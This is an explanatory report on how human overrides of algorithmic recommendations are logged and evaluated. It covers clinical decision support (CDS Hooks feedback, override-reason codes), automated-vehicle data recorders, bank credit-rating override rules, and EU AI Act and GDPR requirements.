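| Person | Doctor 318, general practice; made the first judgement and signed the order |
| Override reason | "Contraindication: kidney function". Comment: "eGFR is 28 today". Entered at 10:08:20 |
| Outcome | Followed for 14 days. No symptoms on day 7; no further antibiotic or hospital admission |
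| Later changes | Outcome added on 16 June by research nurse 22 |

The laboratory had released the new kidney result at 10:01, three minutes after the software took its inputs. The advice was reasonable given the old result, so the developer should make the software check for new results but not change its advice on nitrofurantoin. A developer who knew only that the doctor had overridden the recommendation might have made the software suggest the drug less often for all patients. Rerunning the software that evening would also mislead, because it might recommend cefalexin based on the new result, making the override look like an acceptance.

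The first judgement shows that the doctor had also intended to prescribe nitrofurantoin. She changed her mind after the recommendation appeared, perhaps because it displayed the date of the old test. If so, the recommendation helped her even though she overrode it. The record does not show whether she would have checked for a new result anyway. The patient's recovery does not prove that nitrofurantoin would have failed.

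### The feedback message in CDS Hooks

Hospitals often get advice from software that another company runs, and that company may never learn what the doctor did. CDS Hooks, a clinical decision support standard from the health data organisation HL7, gives hospitals a way to report it. When a doctor opens a chart or begins an order, the hospital's record system can ask an outside service for advice. The service returns a "card", which may contain suggestions and a list of reasons the doctor can give for overriding the advice. The record system can then send the doctor's response to the service in a feedback message.

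The message must identify the card, give the time the doctor acted on it, and record the outcome as "accepted" or "overridden". If the outcome is "accepted", the message must also identify the suggestions the doctor accepted. An override reason is optional and can be an item from the list, a typed comment or both.

Under the current version, 2.0.1, a service may choose whether to support feedback ("MAY"), and a record system is recommended, but not required, to be capable of sending it ("SHOULD"). If the doctor does not interact with a card, the record system sends nothing, partly because the doctor might still act on the card later. The table shows what the service would learn in seven situations.

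| What happens in the hospital | What the service receives |
|---|---|
| The doctor accepts one of two suggestions | "Accepted", with that suggestion's identifier |
| The doctor accepts a suggestion, then lowers the dose before signing | "Accepted", with the suggestion's identifier |
| The doctor dismisses the card and gives a reason | "Overridden", with the reason |
| The doctor dismisses the card without a reason | "Overridden" |
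| The doctor dismisses the card, then orders the suggested test elsewhere | "Overridden" |
| The doctor never touches the card | Nothing |
| The record system never displays the card | Nothing |

The message therefore describes the doctor's response to the card, which can differ from the final action. Developers have noticed the problem in the second row. In *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, posted to HL7's online forum, Strickland (2021) pointed out that a service might suggest a broad category of diagnosis and the doctor might then choose a specific diagnosis, but the feedback would contain only the original suggestion's identifier.

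Missing replies can also distort the acceptance rate. Suppose a service sends 1,000 cards, and doctors accept 100, dismiss 300 and ignore 600. Acceptances make up 25% of the 400 messages the service receives, but doctors accepted only 10% of the cards. The service can count the 600 cards without a reply, but it has no data on whether doctors ignored them or the record system failed to display them. It must also avoid counting a decision twice when it receives several messages about the same card.

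Demand for this information has been uneven. According to its *Change Log*, HL7 dropped an earlier feature for reporting users' responses in version 1.0 and brought it back as feedback in version 2.0. In *Hook-response*, Cardon (2019) asked on the forum how a service could learn whether a user had applied its suggestion. Another developer replied that he had heard no services were using the old feature.

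The next version will not change much. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) shows that the organisation was preparing version 3.0.0 for publication in late November 2026. The draft in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback* keeps the same two outcomes, along with the compulsory time and the optional reason. It allows extra fields, so a hospital and a service could agree to add the time of display and the order the doctor finally signed.

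### A shared list of override reasons

CDS Hooks lets each service write its own list of override reasons. One hospital may record "inaccurate allergy" where another records "allergy is erroneous", which makes their records hard to combine. *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, sets out a taxonomy with six domains and 28 subdomains. The taxonomy covers advice to patients and caregivers as well as to clinicians.

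| Domain | Subdomains | Example of wording for users |
|---|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | 6 | "Already performed" |
| The advice came at a bad time or to the wrong person | 4 | "Not my role" |
| The person disagrees with the evidence | 4 | "Outdated evidence" |
| The person is worried about the effect on health | 4 | "Risks outweigh benefits" |
| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | 4 | "Patient prefers alternative" |
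| The advice is inconvenient or not feasible | 6 | "Not covered by insurance" |

These distinctions matter for attribution. Overrides in the first domain may reveal wrong inputs or a badly written rule. Overrides in the second and sixth are weak evidence of whether the advice was medically sound, so training the system to avoid them could suppress good recommendations.

One obstacle to adoption was that standard medical vocabularies had no codes for most of the subdomains. HL7's *Non-Adherence Reason Codes* (2025) has since given each subdomain a draft code for trial use and added one for patients who refuse without explanation. The original taxonomy had kept that category separate to discourage its use.

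Some of the new definitions do not match the original meanings. One subdomain in the taxonomy covers a patient who has a good reason for the *intended* action, such as a drug that the software warned against. HL7 defines the same code to mean that the *recommended* action is already indicated or ordered. If one hospital used the code to mean "I have a reason to ignore your warning" and another used it to mean "I have already done what you suggest", their pooled data would mix disagreement with agreement.

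Another obstacle is the loss of detail. A doctor might choose "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding", but under the approach Boxwala and colleagues describe, an analyst would receive only the general code for a contraindication. A separate code for every contraindication would make the list unmanageable. Boxwala and colleagues also recommend a data format that can hold both a standard code and the hospital's own wording. CDS Hooks uses a simpler format, and the draft of version 3.0.0 keeps it.

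No one had tried the subdomains in a working hospital system when the report appeared. Four people reviewed the proposed wording in interviews, along with members of the expert group behind the project. Boxwala and colleagues recommend pilot tests in several health systems, including rural ones.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets a stricter requirement for cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control the speed on motorways but require the driver to take over when asked. Each car must have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which logs switches of control between the system and the driver.

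The recorder logs when the driver activates or deactivates the system, and whether they deactivated it with the off switch, the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator. It also logs each request for the driver to take over and the reason, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. Other entries cover emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and occasions when the system overrode the driver by reducing or suppressing their input.

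Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within one second. At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres in a second, so the order of events can matter more than the exact time. The regulation requires entries with the same time to show which came first. It also requires protection against tampering, and the data must survive a serious crash. Investigators must be able to identify the software version.

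The driver never has to type a reason, so they can't choose a quick or flattering one. But "override by steering" describes how the driver took control, not why. The driver may have seen a hazard or knocked the wheel by accident. The recorder can show who was in control at the moment of a crash, which is often the main legal question. It does not store the path the car would have taken without the override, so it cannot show whether the crash would still have happened.

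### What logging costs

A hospital record usually takes more effort from staff. Physicians at the two Saudi hospitals overrode about 4.2 million medication alerts in two and a half years. If giving a reason had taken five seconds each time, they would have spent about 5,800 hours on it, mostly for entries that explained nothing. Several people whom Boxwala and colleagues interviewed suspected that users choose reasons carelessly when they think nobody will read them. The report recommends not asking for a reason unless someone has a use for it.

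Other problems arise because people do read the records. Doctors may choose reasons that sound responsible, and some of Virginia's pretrial officers kept their objections out of the override count by recording them elsewhere. Recording how long each alert stays open could lead doctors to leave alerts on the screen without reading them. Kirchhoff and colleagues warn of the same problem with measures of editing, and advise against using those measures alone to judge performance or set payments.

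Detailed records also threaten the privacy of patients and staff. Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend collecting only necessary data, restricting access by role, storing identities separately and setting a deletion date. For language models, they advise against automatically logging every prompt and answer in full, and suggest redacted samples or coded identifiers instead. But an evaluator needs to know exactly what the person saw, and cannot find a wrong dose in an answer that the hospital has reduced to an identifier. A hospital could compromise by keeping the full text, with tightly restricted access, for a few months so that it can investigate complaints, and keeping a shorter record after that.

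Patients may read the records too, now that many can see their own notes. Boxwala and colleagues therefore want reasons written in respectful language. Doctors may also leave out useful but awkward information, such as a suspicion that the patient isn't taking a medicine.

Finally, someone may alter an entry after a bad outcome. Even an honest correction can do damage if it overwrites the original, because an evaluator can no longer see what the person believed at the time.

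### Remedies and the evidence for them

Automatic capture saves the most work, because software can log every field in the example except the first judgement, the override reason and sometimes the outcome. The Seoul study and the kidney trial are good evidence that linking alerts to later actions gives a more accurate picture than clicks do. It is still unknown whether a standard set of fields would improve evaluations generally, and Kirchhoff and colleagues list this as a question for future studies. Automatic capture also makes surveillance easier, which increases the need for limits on access.

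To record reasons, an organisation could question reviewers about a random sample of both acceptances and overrides. Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 recommendations a month and override 1,000. Asking about every override takes 1,000 questions and makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking about a random 5% of all decisions takes 500 questions, about 450 on acceptances and 50 on overrides, and accepting and overriding are then equally likely to bring extra work. If reviewers answer honestly, their answers about acceptances could also show how often they had reached the same conclusion themselves.

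The drawback is that the estimates would be imprecise. If 40% of overrides have a particular reason, 50 answers would estimate that share to within about 13 percentage points, and four months of answers would estimate it to within about 7. The organisation could ask about 20% of overrides instead, which would give a margin of about 6 points each month, but people would then be four times as likely to be questioned after overriding a recommendation as after accepting one. Either way, the software should select cases only after the decision, so that nobody can avoid a question by changing their decision.

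This kind of sampling seems to be untested as a way to get better override reasons. The closest evidence is the comparison of ten US sites, which suggests that requiring a reason deters few overrides. It does not show whether sampling would improve the reasons given. Researchers have more directly tested asking for a first judgement, with mixed results.

Separating learning from discipline could make people more candid. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overseers who correct individual outputs, those who study many cases to improve a system, and those who enforce rules. The people improving the system need to see patterns but rarely need names. A hospital could give them records with codes in place of names and keep the key with someone outside the doctors' management. This works less well in a small clinic, where the only cardiologist is easy to identify,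 and a hospital cannot promise that a court will never demand the records.

Aviation has used this approach since 1976, when US pilots began reporting safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish pilots, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The scheme's survival shows that people will report problems on these terms, but pilots volunteer their reports, whereas a hospital would log every override. The Partners HealthCare study of override comments shows the value of sending them to people who can fix the alerts, but it did not measure whether doing so made doctors more honest.

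Tamper-evident storage makes altered entries detectable. One method uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from data and that changes if the data change. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. If someone alters entry 5 of 100, the hashes from entry 5 onwards no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, who can check it against the log later. To correct a mistake, staff add a new entry and leave the old one in place.

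Engineers have tested the technique thoroughly in other fields. Certificate Transparency, a system that exposes wrongly issued security certificates for websites, uses a related method on a very large scale. But the technique protects only what people enter, so it cannot detect a false override reason or a decision that nobody logged.

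## Rules that require overrides to be recorded

Most organisations can decide how much to record about overrides, but European banks that rate borrowers with their own models have less choice. Such a bank sorts borrowers into grades, each with an estimated probability of default (failure to repay), and these estimates help determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. A credit officer who learns that a company has just lost its main customer can override the model and give the company a worse grade.

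### Bank credit ratings

Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), requires a bank to document when people may override a grade and who may approve an override. The bank must also document each override and who was responsible for it, and analyse how loans whose grades were overridden perform, including the results of each person's overrides. The duty covers changes to the model's inputs as well as its output. If a credit officer adjusted an entry to get a different grade, as one pretrial officer in Virginia did with a risk tool, the bank would have to document that as an override.

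These records let a supervisor check whether the model or the officers came closer. Suppose the model puts 200 companies in a grade with a 4% chance of default, officers move them all to a grade with a 1% chance, and six default. The model implied eight defaults and the officers two. Six fits the model's estimate well, while six or more would happen only about 2% of the time if the officers were right. (This treats the companies as independent. Many can fail together in a recession, so a supervisor would want several years of data.)

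The analysis by person is much weaker. An officer who made 20 of those overrides would have a 44% chance of seeing no defaults even if the model was right about every company, so a clean record is only weak evidence of good judgement.

The bank's analysis also has the selective labels problem, because a worse grade can lead the bank to refuse the loan. Suppose officers downgrade 100 applicants and the bank refuses 80 of them. The other 20 are probably the ones that worried the officers least. If all 20 repay, the downgrades will look too harsh, although nobody knows how many of the 80 would have defaulted. When officers upgrade an applicant and the bank lends, the bank eventually finds out whether the applicant repays. The analysis is therefore better at identifying officers who are too lenient than officers who are too strict.

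Overrides also affect calibration, in which a bank sets each grade's default probability to match long-run default rates. One bank asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) whether it could leave overrides out when calibrating a new model. It argued that officers could not determine in hindsight which of the new model's grades they would have overridden in old cases, and that the old overrides might rest on information the new model already used.

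The EBA replied that calibration should generally use the grades after overrides. A bank without a suitable history of those grades must treat the gap as a deficiency, correct for it as far as possible and add a safety margin to its estimates. A larger margin usually requires the bank to hold more capital, so losing override records can cost it money.

Estimates calibrated this way describe human-with-AI performance. That suits their purpose, because the capital has to cover the loans as the bank actually grades them. But the estimates could be wrong if the bank stopped allowing overrides. To judge the model alone, the bank also needs the grades from before the overrides.

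### Whether frequent overrides prove a model unfit

The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) also makes institutions document overrides and analyse the reasons for them. Its *Input and Output Overrides* goes further and bars institutions from considering a model fit for purpose if people override it "frequently and materially". They must recalibrate or replace such a model.

This makes sense if people override the model because it is wrong. If officers keep moving grades in the same direction and later defaults show they were right, the model's estimates are off and recalibration would help. But the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, and most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. Similarly, a loan officer whose bonus depends on lending has a reason to upgrade weak borrowers. If officers did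 this often, the bank would have to recalibrate or replace a sound model, and they could override the next one just as often.

Other parts of the rule guard against this. Institutions may not ignore an approved model because its output is commercially disappointing, and risk managers must review overrides by the business side before they take effect. The development and validation teams must find out whether weaknesses in the model caused the overrides, but their findings do not affect the verdict on a frequently overridden model.

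The rule is easier to defend as a precaution. Loans can take years to go bad, and a supervisor may not want to wait. And if officers change most of the grades, the model has little influence on lending, however accurate it is. These are good reasons to investigate quickly, but they do not show that the model is at fault. The performance analysis in the EU rule could help establish whether it is. CBUAE also requires limits on how often and how far people override a model. Virginia's 15% guideline shows the risk of such limits, since some pretrial officers responded to it by moving their objections into written narratives.

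### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to many more kinds of decision, but it is less explicit about overrides. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, or AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponement covers the articles on logging, human oversight and deployers' duties, but not the right to an explanation.

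| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Provider | The system can log events automatically | December 2, 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | The design lets people oversee the system and override its output | December 2, 2027 |
| 26, use of the system | Deployer | Competent people oversee the system; the deployer keeps its logs for at least six months | December 2, 2027 |
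| 86, explanation | Deployer | An affected person can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2, 2026 |

None of these articles expressly requires anyone to store the recommendation and the final action together. Article 12 ties logging to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale and helping the deployer monitor it. Mahale points out that the article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Even then, the log must identify who verified a match but need not include what they concluded. A credit-scoring provider could log every score and leave out the loan decisions, which are usually in the bank's own software.

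*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes Article 14 as requiring that, where appropriate, the person in charge can disregard, override or stop an output. A system with a working override button could meet that requirement even if it kept no record of overrides. Article 26 makes deployers keep the logs that the system generates, but it does not make them add a final action that the system never logged. A careful provider would probably link each output to the final action anyway, because it is hard to monitor a system without knowing what people did with its advice.

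Article 86 comes closest to requiring attribution, because a deployer that has to explain the system's role in a refusal would need to know whether the refusal followed the system's recommendation or overrode it. An employer that has not kept the recommendation can describe how its managers normally use the software, but not whether they followed its recommendation for a given applicant. The article covers only Annex III systems, so a patient could not use it to ask about an alert from a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

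### A right to an explanation without a record

Mahale argues that these dates leave a gap of about 16 months. People have had a right to an explanation since August 2026, but until December 2027 the Act does not require anyone to keep the logs that could support one. Article 73(6) has also required providers to investigate serious incidents since August 2026, but it does not specify any record for the investigation to use. It does forbid providers to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before they have told the authorities.

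Part of the gap would remain after 2027. Providers must keep the general description of a system for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. A borrower can easily default after that, by which time the log that would show whether anyone overrode the score may no longer exist. Authorities will be able to demand logs, but in most cases the provider will have chosen how detailed they are. (Banks will keep their logs under existing financial rules, which Mahale notes were not designed for tracing causes.)

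A technical standard could supply the missing detail. The European Commission has asked the standards bodies for one on logging, but it asked only that the standard cover everything in Article 12, which omits that detail. A draft was open for comment until August 2026. Its contents are not public, so it may go further than the request. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26, and could use them to recommend recording the final action.

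Article 86 gives people a right to learn from the deployer what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Mahale does not argue that it entitles anyone to learn which internal step of an AI agent produced its output, and the deployer may know little about how the system works internally.

A stronger objection to the claim that the right already exists in practice is based on Article 111(2), as amended in July 2026. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to operators only if the systems' design later changes significantly. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, calls this a grace period. Every Annex III system in use today was on the market before the December 2027 start date. Read literally, the amendment means that nobody can yet demand an explanation from the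 operator of any of them. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.

A court might reject that literal reading, because it would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for 16 months even though legislators chose not to postpone it. If the reading is right, an affected person doesn't have the record and, for now, has no right to an explanation. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

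### When a decision counts as automated

Data protection law also bears on overrides because it gives people extra protection against important decisions that no human really made. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that EU data protection authorities, in their guidelines, interpreted "solely" to cover decisions that get only a token human review. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether the lender's staff ever depart from the score could therefore matter legally.

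In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for Uber (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority found that Uber had used automated systems to deactivate drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal.

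The UK replaced its version of this rule on February 5, 2026. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way, but they must inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

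The articles do not require a record of overrides. The closest to a requirement is draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) advises organisations to record how a human was involved in the decision. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

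Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view in September 2026. Crick reports that it concluded that having a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a UK government department on science, adds that reviewers also need the time and practical power to act on their view.

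The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

An ordinary log could not show whether reviewers met the committee's standard, because it records agreement and deference in the same way. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests that, as a cautious default, organisations should treat a system as if it were operating on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The document does not claim to interpret the law.

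### How a missing record can mislabel a decision

Whether a decision is legally automated depends on what people did, but a regulator or court often has to work that out from records. Suppose a lender's software recommends approving a loan, but an officer reads the file and refuses the loan. If the lender stores only the refusal and labels it as the system's decision, this undisclosed override makes a human decision look automated. The applicant may spend months challenging a score that was in their favour, and the lender may be unable to prove that anyone reviewed the case.

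An undisclosed failure to review has the opposite effect. If the software recommends refusal and the officer clicks "reviewed" without opening the file, the record shows human involvement when there was none. Under the UK rules the decision is solely automated, but the lender may not realise it owes the applicant safeguards. This mistake is usually worse for the applicant, who may never learn they could have asked for a person to look at the case.

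The override rate doesn't show which decisions were automated. A reviewer who studies a case and agrees with the software has still been involved, so a lender with no overrides might be reviewing every application properly. Overrides in some cases also don't show that anyone reviewed the rest. Suppose a reviewer opens 200 of 1,000 applications, overrides the software on 50 of them, and accepts its recommendations on the 800 unopened ones. Under the ICO draft, those 800 decisions had no meaningful human involvement, even though the 5% override rate suggests active review. A log of which files the reviewer opened would identify those decisions.
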